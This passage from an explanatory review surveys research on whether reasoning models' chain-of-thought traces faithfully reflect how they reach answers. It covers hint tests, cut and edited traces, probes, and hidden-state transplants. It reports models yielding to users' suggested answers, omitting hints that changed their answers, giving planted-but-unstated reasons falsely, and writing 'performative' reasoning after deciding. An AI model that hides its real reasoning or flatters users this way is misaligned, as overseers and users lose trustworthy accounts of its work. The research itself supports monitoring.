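Qwen also gave way much less often when it reasoned, on 12.0% of questions instead of 30.1%. Multiplying the rates gives, per hundred questions, about six cases with reasoning in which the text was right but the answer was wrong, and about four without it. Cases in which the text no longer supported the right answer fell from about 26 to six. Reasoning mainly kept Qwen from giving way, and contradictions between text and answer make up a large share of the few cases that remain. Feng, Chen and colleagues similarly found in *Good Arguments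 Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning generally makes models less likely to yield to users, although some models justified yielding with faulty logic.

It's also uncertain how many of the contradictions are real. The model that judged each trace read at most 6,000 characters of it. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, the judge could have missed a late change of answer. GPT-4o agreed with the judge on 86 of 100 contradictory cases, but it read the same shortened text. Li and colleagues also tried to repair the answers by having the model answer again in line with its trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this turned 56% of the answers it was applied to from right to wrong and corrected 13%. They found that traces written under pressure contain both the right option and the user's, so some of these traces may have supported one option less clearly than the labels suggest.

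None of this evidence covers physics separately. Li and colleagues dropped GPQA Diamond because its long questions exceeded their computers' memory. In a set of school mathematics problems, where the answer is the last number in the working, only 32% of the first wrong answers came with a trace that still supported the right answer. That suggests contradictions between trace and answer may be less common in numerical physics problems than in multiple-choice ones, but the figure is based on only 25 cases.

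### From planted hints to ordinary physics problems

If a model answers 9.9 m/s without a hint and 13 m/s with one, and its trace never mentions the hint, the trace is probably missing something that led to the answer. Repeated runs can make this nearly certain. Suppose (the counts are again invented) that the model answers 13 m/s in 1 of 20 runs without the hint and 18 of 20 with it. The hint then accounts for about 17 of those 18 answers, so there is about a 94% chance that it caused any given one.

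This shows that the trace is incomplete, but its steps may still have contributed to the answer. To find out whether they did, researchers have to intervene in the trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this by planting text in the trace instead of in the question.

The 25% mention rate covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. It leaves out every case in which the model ignored the hint and worked from the physics, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary traces are unfaithful. The results apply most directly when a user supplies something like a hint, as a student does by writing "I got 13 m/s, is that right?" A derivation that supports the student's answer is not independent confirmation of it.

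Most physics problems contain no hint about the answer. The model may still have recalled the answer from a similar exercise, or solved the problem using energy when its trace uses forces, and hint tests are poorly suited to detecting either. Researchers can add a professor's opinion to a question or leave it out, but they can't do the same with what the model remembers.

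## Experiments that cut, edit or replace the trace

If a model relies on its trace, changing the trace should change the answer. This test goes back to a 2023 study at Anthropic, in which researchers cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it and replaced it with meaningless filler. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that cutting or corrupting the trace in the Anthropic study often left the answer unchanged, though how often depended on the task.

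### Cutting the trace short

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off its trace and makes it reply immediately. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, collected forced answers from three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models at every tenth of the trace, from no trace to the full trace. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

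One of the GPQA questions asks which of four planets is densest. Planet a is a copy of Earth, and b has twice Earth's mass and the same density. The other two have Earth's composition, with five times its mass (c) or half of it (d). The answer is c, because stronger gravity compresses a heavier planet more. In its full trace, gpt-oss-20b recalls that the radius R of such a planet grows roughly as its mass M to the power 0.27, so its density is proportional to

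M / R³ = M / M^0.81 = M^0.19

This makes c about 5^0.19 ≈ 1.36 times as dense as Earth (the trace has 1.3). But c already appears in the trace as the likely answer before the formula. If the model were forced to answer at that earlier point and also chose c, the calculation would look more like a check on the answer than its source.

This question also shows how a forced answer can mislead. The answer sheet lists the planets in a different order, so planet c is option D, and the model matches the planet to its letter only near the end of the trace. A model cut off earlier could identify the right planet and still give the wrong letter.

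Qwen3-4B also gives the right answer, D, after 7,639 tokens, but unlike the other trace, its trace doesn't get there by calculation. The trace goes back and forth on whether planets of the same composition have the same density, and settles on c partly because "it's likely that the intended answer is option c".

On average, the models became more accurate as they saw more of their traces, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. To check that the content caused these gains, Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with other text of the same length. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, in percent. It leaves out Qwen3-8B because a recurring formatting problem spoiled many of its final answers.

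| Model | No trace | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Own trace, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | 65.7 | 40.4 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | 73.1 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 42.6 |

Extra length and a style that resembles reasoning therefore explain little of the gain. The models needed text about the specific question, in the right order. Ballon and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether the traces are faithful. A trace usually states an answer near its end, and a model could copy that answer without using any of the earlier steps.

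Small models do seem to copy in this way. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, each ending with a line that stated the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, but only by 4 points when Garcia first removed the answer line. When Garcia instead kept every step correct and changed only the stated answer, models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right, while Qwen2.5-32B followed the false answer only about 1% of the time. Studies that edit traces need open models, and many use small ones, so some of their results may partly reflect copying.

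### How early the answer settles

Cutting the trace at many points also shows when the forced answer stops changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. This average includes tasks that only required choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the answers never changed, not counting brief changes.

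*Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar result for its comparison model. The answer settled before the end in 88% of traces on one test and 83% on the other. In half of all traces it settled within the first 36% of the text, and wrong answers often settled early too.

Garcia, by contrast, found that models had committed to their final answer early in fewer than 5% of the arithmetic problems. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can often recognise a likely option among four, but it can't easily guess a number that takes several steps to compute. Numerical physics problems are more like the arithmetic problems in this respect, so models may commit to an answer later on them than on GPQA.

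The title of Datta and colleagues' paper goes further than the evidence. Even if the model gives 9.9 m/s for the block problem whenever it is forced to answer, from the first line onwards, the later lines may still be a real check that would have caught a mistake. An early forced answer can also match the final one by luck. Forcing an answer also interrupts the model, while reading its internal activity with a probe does not.

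### Right answers that further reasoning loses

Some models do worse on a question after reasoning about it. In Ballon and colleagues' study, models answered 7–11% of the GPQA questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 4–5%.

A follow-up used the same method with Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, on all of GPQA Diamond and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The model gave the right answer at some point along the trace but finished with a wrong one on 14.9% of these 1,198 questions, and on 28.8% of the GPQA questions alone. These rates are higher than those Ballon and colleagues found, partly because they count a right answer at any cut point, whereas Ballon and colleagues compared only the first and last.

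The follow-up suggests that a model can be in a state of "fragile correctness", in which it favours the right answer but is liable to lose it. Some of these cases could be lucky guesses, since each question has only four options. When the model attempted the affected questions again from the start, it lost the right answer again in 46.8% of cases. In about a quarter, it had given the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which is harder to explain as guessing. But high confidence is only weak evidence against guessing, because Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rises along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones. A more direct test would keep the trace up to the point where the answer was right and have the model continue from there many times.

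These losses are still evidence that traces matter. The question and the model are the same at both cuts, so apart from random variation, the text between the cuts must have changed the answer. The comparison doesn't show which sentence in that text was responsible, or whether the sentence's meaning mattered.

It is unclear how often this happens in physics, because neither study reports its GPQA results by subject. Ballon and colleagues do find that the benefit of reasoning varies a lot between the subjects in MMLU-Pro, one of which is physics.

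### Planting a thought

Researchers can also add text to the trace that the model didn't write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* does this with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without the added text, the three models it tested included a particular item, Einstein in this example, more than 99% of the time. The experimenters then began the trace with a decision to leave that item out and either a mild reason or an absurd one ("I HATE HUMAN").

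With the mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 included the item in 43.6% of its lists and Qwen3-235B in 7.1%. With the absurd reason, the rates were 26.4% and 8.1%. When the experimenters asked why the item was missing, R1 gave the planted reason 35.3% of the time if it was mild and 5.1% if it was absurd. The models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* makes a good case that text in a trace can control an answer, and that a model's later account of its reasons is much less reliable than the trace.

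It's less clear how far this applies to physics. The planted text was an instruction, and there is no correct list of great scientists for the model to check against. If someone planted "I must use cos 30°" in the block problem, the model could check the cosine against the geometry in the question.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, used questions that have right answers, from GPQA Diamond and a set of factual questions in MMLU. They inserted a false step into a trace and had the model continue from there. Some false steps listed the options under the wrong letters, and others changed the wording of the option the model had originally chosen. A model passed if it rejected the false step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match.

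The six models passed 46–58% of the time on GPQA. They passed more often when the false step began with "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in" than when it looked like ordinary reasoning. When the false step put options under the wrong letters, they passed 40–69% of the time with that opening and 29–46% without it.

One of the failures shows how hard these results are to interpret. QwQ-32B was leaning towards 19%, which was option B in the question. The inserted step listed the options again, with 19% as option C. QwQ still chose "B) 19%" and didn't mention the new list. Xiong and colleagues count this as unfaithful because QwQ neither objected to the inserted step nor followed it. But QwQ could still read the question, which contradicted the inserted list, so it was right to ignore the list. It should have mentioned the conflict, but that is a small fault. None of the insertions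 in these tests changed a step in a derivation, for example by replacing a sine with a cosine.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the answer follows the conclusion of the trace. They added a sentence to the end of a finished trace, stating that a wrong option was the most appropriate. On GPQA, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces chose that option 17% of the time if it could write an explanation first, and 40% of the time if it had to answer immediately. When the added text included a plausible argument for the wrong option, the rates rose to 43% and 63%.

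These low rates are weak evidence that the model ignores its trace. If several thousand tokens support B and one unsupported sentence at the end gives D, a model that relies on the whole trace should probably answer B. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the stated conclusion isn't always a failure.

Their clearest result is that, for four of the six models, about 30% of the GPQA answers depended on whether the model wrote an explanation between the trace and the answer. The requested explanation can therefore change the answer as well as describe it, at least when the trace ends in a contradiction.

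### When a model repairs an edit

Most edited traces contain text that the model would have been unlikely to write, and the model may detect this and recover. Ballon and colleagues measured how often a model recovers from traces that went wrong without editing. They took partial traces that had led Qwen3-4B to a wrong answer on GPQA and gave them to the stronger gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss had to answer immediately, it was right 25.5% of the time and repeated Qwen's wrong answer 51.6% of the time. When it could continue the reasoning first, it was right 62.2% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 19.2% of the time.

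An experiment can therefore find strong or weak reliance on the same text, depending on how much opportunity the model has to recover from the change. In Nwadike and colleagues' test, a model that still answers 9.9 m/s after someone changes 4.9 to 5.9 may have ignored the trace, or it may have multiplied 9.8 by sin 30° again and found the error. A reader can tell which happened if the model writes down the correction. If the model corrects the error without writing that down, the trace is incomplete, even though the model may have read every line of it.

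A model can also reach its answer in more than one way. If a trace solves the block problem using forces and then again using energy, deleting either solution should leave the answer of 9.9 m/s unchanged. An experimenter who deleted them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the model used neither. This mistake is especially likely with traces like R1's, which repeatedly return to the same result.

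A changed answer is easier to interpret. If the model answers 10.9 m/s after the edit, it must have used the 5.9. But this shows only that it used the number when someone else put it there. In an ordinary run, the model might already have had the answer before it wrote 4.9, in which case the number would not have affected the answer.

### Supplying the correct physics

*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) comes closest to running these experiments on physics. Seven models that can read images see a diagram or a series of frames and fill in a form with the initial state of the scene, the physical law and the change it produces, the resulting state, and the answer. For the block problem, the first entry would give the slope and the block at rest, and the second would give an acceleration of g sin θ down the slope. The models write these steps because they are asked to, so the form may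 differ from any private trace, and Bourigault doesn't claim that it reveals how a model computes.

The experiment gives the models correct versions of some of these entries and measures the effect on their answers. For GPT-4o, the correct initial state raised accuracy by 2 points, which is within the noise, and adding the correct law and change raised it by another 19. For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains were 16 and 30 points. These models evidently used the physics they were given, and they had more trouble working out what would happen than reading the picture. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) supports this for the same Qwen model, tracing a large share of its failures in a sample of 500 physics problems to a wrong or incomplete physical description. The large gains are not very surprising, though, since the entry for the law can include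 the equation and the predicted change, which leaves little to work out.

The strongest models scored lower when they were given correct entries. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9 points when it received the correct state and another 13 when it also received the correct law and change. GPT-5.5 lost 7 points with the state and regained 1 with the law and change. Bourigault suggests that the supplied entries disrupted checks these models normally make on their own readings.

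A simpler explanation is that the supplied entries replaced some of the models' own working. Opus answered 73.2% of the questions correctly when it filled in the whole form, but only 31.4% when it had to give only the answer. In the runs with supplied entries, Opus was told to answer based on the information provided, so it may have written less before answering. If so, its drop in accuracy is evidence that it needs to write out its working even when it is given the physics.

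Opus also gave different answers with and without the form in 84% of cases, but this figure is doubtful. It would mean that about half of the answers Opus got right without the form became wrong with it. The comparison may have counted the same answer as different when only the wording changed.

Bourigault also edited the correct entries, for instance by reversing a force, and checked whether the answer changed. The commercial models changed their answers 84.1% of the time. This shows that they can reason from a stated force when a prompt directs them to it, but not that they rely on the forces they state themselves, because the edits were to a reference solution.

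The study also used a program to check the working behind right answers. The program found a fault in 18% of these cases for Opus and 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of the faults may not be real, because one check looks for expected words. For a block on a slope, these words include "force" and "incline", so a sound solution from energy conservation could fail if it used none of them.

### Training on invalid traces

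A researcher who trains a model from scratch can choose what kind of trace it learns to write. Puduppully and colleagues did this with very small models (124 million parameters) and computer-generated arithmetic problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, and asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. A program can check every line of the trace, including whether each step uses the right quantities.

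The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. One group learned from correct traces, another from traces for other problems, and a third from traces whose opening sentences had shuffled tokens. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
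| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model that learned from other problems' traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote was about something else. The model that wrote no trace did better, at 87.6%. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without writing anything down, so the 82% is only weak evidence that the content of a trace doesn't matter. On harder problems, both models did little better than one that always answered 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

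With 30% of the trace's sentences shuffled, the model never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as with no trace. However, the shuffled part kept all the names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was in order, so the model still had a lot of useful information.

Even the model that learned only from correct traces wrote invalid ones on problems harder than those in its training. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). In 352 of these, the checking program could not parse the trace, so the fault may have been partly in the layout. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was still right, usually because that quantity happened to have the right value or because the model later multiplied the error by zero.

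Coincidences of the first kind are common when there are only 23 possible numbers, but should be rarer in physics. The second kind does occur in physics. For example, a wrong value for the force on a wall doesn't affect the work done if the wall doesn't move.

Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured validity, not faithfulness, so some of these invalid traces may still accurately record how the model reached its answer. They also warn against applying their percentages to leading models, which are much larger and trained on very different text.

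They also found that a trace can look well planned just because the training examples did. The model trained on correct traces almost never computed a quantity it didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they kept the text of some problems but asked the original model for a different quantity, it sometimes added steps that only the old question required.

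## Measurements of the model's internal activity

Measuring a model's internal activity while it writes doesn't interrupt the model, unlike cutting or editing its trace. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from hidden states. Suppose researchers want to know when a model settles on an option in a multiple-choice question. They run the model on several thousand questions, save the hidden states from one layer, and label each with the option that the model finally chose. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

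p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until its probabilities fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

If a probe predicts a label well, the model's hidden states contain information about that label, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about its own linear probes. It also applies to the probe that Mishra and colleagues used to predict which physics problems an irrelevant fact would affect.

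### Answers that are readable before the trace states them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its trace. The first applied a probe to the model's hidden states up to that point. The second forced the model to answer at that point. The third used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text so far and returned the option that the model seemed to favour, or "N/A" if this was unclear. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on questions from GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU.

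Boppana and colleagues' probe could combine hidden states from many tokens and give more weight to the informative ones. It predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all points in R1's MMLU traces. A linear probe that read one token at a time was right 31.9% of the time, close to chance, so the answer is not readable at every token. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to 157 GPQA questions, where they predicted the final answer 67.8% of the time for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

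A probe this flexible might solve some questions itself instead of reading the model's answer. To rule this out, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. This control is weak because even a probe that solves the questions itself could not predict random labels on new questions. The forced answers are better evidence because they involve no probe and gave similar results.

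On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved gradually. To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes at every 5% of the trace:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

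Suppose, for example, that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The slopes per full trace are 0.10 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.50. The table shows the measured gaps, with a second column that uses forced answers instead of the probe.

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
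| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. By this measure, R1's traces are performative on MMLU but hardly at all on GPQA. The contrast is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA is still about half its gap on MMLU.

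The measure compares only how fast the accuracies rise, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero. On GPQA the probes and forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor, so a gap of 0.012 doesn't mean that R1's text revealed each answer as soon as R1 had it. The monitor also had instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably lowered its accuracy near the start.

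The difference between the tests is consistent with how the models work. Most MMLU questions test factual recall, and a large model can often retrieve a fact in a single pass through its layers. On a question about the historical meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change. GPQA questions more often require one result before the next step can start. The model may have to write down the first result before it can continue, and until then there is no answer for a probe to find.

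If this explanation is right, a model that knows less should take longer to settle on an answer to the same question. Boppana and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they used MMLU to test smaller models trained on R1's traces. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. But the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters differed little from one another, and some of their probes failed to train properly.

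Even on hard questions, much of the trace may come after the answer has settled. When the researchers stopped R1 on GPQA as soon as the probe was 80% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they cut half of the tokens and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. As with early forced answers, the cut text may still have included real checks.

None of these figures is for physics alone. If physics made up its usual 43% of the GPQA questions, about 68 of the 157 were physics. Boppana and colleagues published the predictions for each response, so anyone could separate them by subject. Physics problems with several dependent steps should give results similar to those for GPQA as a whole, but questions a model can answer from memory, such as which quantities an elastic collision conserves, could give results closer to those for MMLU.

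### Do changes of course match changes inside the model?

Counts of abandoned ideas can't show whether a model that writes "wait" has really changed its mind. Boppana and colleagues used their monitor to mark each step of R1's MMLU traces where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. These traces contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

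The paper's abstract describes such changes as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, which is too strong. R1 changed course a bit less than half as often when the probe was confident throughout. Combining these rates with R1's overall rate of 0.038 suggests that about 85% of the changes fell in the less confident traces, partly because those traces were longer and more numerous. A trace can also miss the 90% threshold without any large shift if the probe starts out unsure and becomes more confident.

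If a written reversal reflects an internal one, the two should also happen at about the same time. They do in one of the paper's examples, a question about the output of a line of Python. The probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote in its trace that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too.

Across all the traces, written changes of course did not consistently follow jumps in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points and checked the next ten steps for a change of course. In R1's traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as elsewhere on MMLU, but there was no such pattern on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, some comparisons suggest that the written change comes first, and on GPQA changes of course were less common after a jump than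 without one. The results also depended heavily on the chosen jump size and number of steps. A reader of a physics trace can take a reversal as a weak sign that the model was unsure, but not as a record of when it changed its answer.

### An answer, or the next word

A probe that finds an answer in a hidden state may only be finding the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on artificial logic problems with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, taken at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate that came next 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

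This could have undermined *Reasoning Theater*, since a trace that goes through options A to D keeps naming possible answers. But when Han and colleagues used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues on MMLU, with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, they found the opposite. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and the probe was often right before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, which would not happen if the probe were solving the questions itself. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the result.

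The same doubt applies to a second study of timing, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, some of which aren't reasoning models. At each step they checked whether the model's internal probability for the correct answer was above 0.3, and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and on 70–81% of steps in GPQA Diamond, depending on the model. Most mismatches came after the internal probability had stopped changing, which fits Boppana and colleagues' account.

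However, Li, Yang and colleagues got the internal probability by converting a hidden state directly into predictions for the next token, so this probability may partly measure what the model is about to write. The agreement on GPQA may also be inflated. If a small model never finds the correct answer, neither its hidden states nor its text will contain it, and every step counts as agreement. The researchers also tested causation by removing the part of the hidden state that points to the answer's token. On a planning task, this changed whether one model was right in up to 11 of 20 cases. This shows that the model needs that component to produce its answer, but not that it had decided on the answer early.

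### Energy in the hidden states

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for a physical quantity in a model's internal activity, whereas the work so far looks for answers. They simulated three masses joined in a line by two springs and gave Qwen3-14B the positions as text for between 32 and 512 time steps. The model then had to predict the third mass's positions for 32 more steps, while the researchers kept supplying the true positions of the other two. It wrote only numbers, with no reasoning trace. Its predictions improved as it saw more of the motion.

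The prompt listed positions but no energies. The total energy of the system is

E = Σ ½ m v² + Σ ½ k (stretch)²

where the first sum covers the masses and the second the springs. Song and colleagues saved the hidden state just before the model wrote each position of the third mass. They then calculated how strongly each number in it correlated with the total energy, with its kinetic and potential parts, and with the difference between those parts.

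Some numbers in the model's internal activity correlated well with these quantities, most strongly in the middle layers and more so when the model was given a longer history. The same pattern appeared for two and four masses and in smaller Qwen models. Correlations with random values of the same size as the energy were much weaker. Correlations with the kinetic and potential energy were higher when the model's prediction succeeded than when it failed, but correlations with the position of the third mass were higher when it failed. In nearly all the failed predictions, the model wrote an almost constant position, so these comparisons may not apply to other errors.

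The result for total energy is the least secure. Springs without friction conserve energy, so E has only one value for each simulated motion, and the researchers compared only 20 successful motions with 20 failed ones. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a few of them could match 20 values quite well by chance. The random control is a fair comparison only if its values also stayed constant during each motion. Kinetic and potential energy change over time, so they provide better evidence.

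Song and colleagues used calculus to estimate how much each number in the model's hidden state contributed to the digits the model wrote. In successful predictions, the numbers that correlated most with energy also tended to contribute most, chiefly in the middle layers. In failed predictions there was almost no such relation. This is some evidence that the model uses the energy-related activity, but a number can correlate with energy and affect the output for some other reason. Song and colleagues did not run the stronger test of altering this activity to see whether the predictions changed. They considered it but thought it unclear how to construct a suitable change for a continuous quantity.

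The study suggests that a model can track something like energy without writing the word. A model that writes out the block problem in terms of forces could therefore also be using energy without its trace showing it. It is still unknown whether any model does this, because Song and colleagues tested a model that wrote no reasoning.

### Transplanting hidden states

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from one run of a model into another, instead of only reading them. They used 1,319 school arithmetic problems and two small models that aren't reasoning models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. First they had the model solve a problem step by step and saved the hidden states for every token it wrote, at about half of the layers. Then they gave it the same problem with an instruction to write only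 the final number. Just before it began to answer, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with one of the saved ones and let it continue.

Without a transplant, LLaMA answered 8.7% of the problems correctly when told to write only the number, and 84.6% when it worked step by step. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one transplant led to the right answer. Qwen's corresponding figures were 19.8%, 89.2% and 99.7%. LLaMA got 211 problems wrong when it worked step by step, and for 205 of them, a transplant from that working gave the right answer.

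These success rates count a problem as a success if even one transplant succeeded. A typical worked solution by LLaMA has about 170 tokens, so with 16 layers there were roughly 2,700 transplants per problem. On the problems where the working had failed, an average of 12.6% of transplants succeeded. That is too many for the successes to be rare accidents, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which transplants had succeeded.

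It is also unclear whether the transplanted states contained solutions. After many transplants, the model wrote out its working again despite the instruction. LLaMA was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full working, but only 10.8% of the time when it wrote just a final answer, barely better than with no transplant. Transplants from the first quarter of the working succeeded most often, and those from verbs succeeded more often than those from numbers. These results would be expected if a transplant often just makes the model reason step by step, giving it a second attempt at the problem.

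One of the paper's own examples supports the same conclusion. A spring creates one jellyfish every second, and the problem asks how many five such springs create in four hours. LLaMA first calculated that four hours contain 144,000 seconds, ten times too many. The transplanted hidden state that fixed this error came from the word "jellyfish" at the first layer, so it probably contained little more than the word itself. LLaMA most likely solved the problem afresh when it then wrote the correct calculation, 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000.

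Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the transplants mattered by replacing successful ones with random numbers of the same overall size. Only 20.7% still worked. This rules out mere disturbance of the model's activity as the main cause, but the content that mattered could still be a general push towards step-by-step work.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks, from arithmetic and logic to film recommendations, but none in physics. For each question, they sorted the saved states by whether transplanting them gave the right answer. They averaged each group and subtracted half of the "failed" average from the "successful" one. Then they turned the model's hidden state towards the resulting vector once before it answered. LLaMA's average accuracy rose from 46% to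 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, both higher than with step-by-step working. The models wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of 200 or more. LLaMA now correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without working, and Qwen 70%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that the method uses the correct answer to build the change that produces it. This is a serious limitation on tasks with few options. Suppose the correct answer is "true", and some transplants lead the model to write "true" and others "false". Averaging the states that led to "true" tends to produce "true" again, whether or not the model had worked anything out. The average of the failed states had the opposite effect, leaving LLaMA with only 7% of its answers right on true-or-false logic expressions, far fewer than guessing would give.

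Arithmetic answers are harder to produce in this way, but a simpler effect may have contributed to those results. Applying the average of the changes for all the questions in a task helped very little on most tasks, but on the school arithmetic problems it raised LLaMA's score from 9% to 32% and Qwen's from 20% to 44%. The averaged change can't contain the answer to any particular question, so it probably made the models write out some steps. The change built for each question raised LLaMA's score to 86%, so the hidden states do seem to contain something specific to the question, which could be a useful interpretation of the problem rather than a finished solution.

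### Values that are readable but unused

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a model may not use information that a probe can find. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", never writing the country's name. At the last word of the prompt, the country could be read from the hidden state 92–100% of the time in all but the early layers. But when Merin replaced that whole hidden state with one from a prompt about a city in another country, at any layer up to the twentieth of 28, the answer didn't change. When Merin instead replaced only the part of the hidden state at the city's name that represents the country, the answer changed to the other country's capital in 79% of cases.

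So the model worked out an intermediate result and used it without writing it down, but at a different place from the one many probing studies examine. A physics trace could leave out a step in the same way.

Calculated values are harder to test for, because a probe may just be reading the numbers in the question. Merin found that changing a single digit in a problem left a trace in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, as did an irrelevant number and even the name of a colour. A probe that seems to find the 5 in 4 + 1 = 5 might therefore be combining the 4 and the 1 itself. Merin counts a value as computed only if a probe can read it better than copies of the inputs would allow, and if it changes correctly when plus is replaced with minus in the problem. A separate test replaces the value and checks whether the answer changes to match.

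Merin applied these tests to a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out sub-answers only while they write their reasoning. A typical problem is a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1, where the sub-answer is b = 5 and the final answer is a = 6. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a probe at the end of the prompt identified b correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The probe result alone suggests that the model had already computed b.

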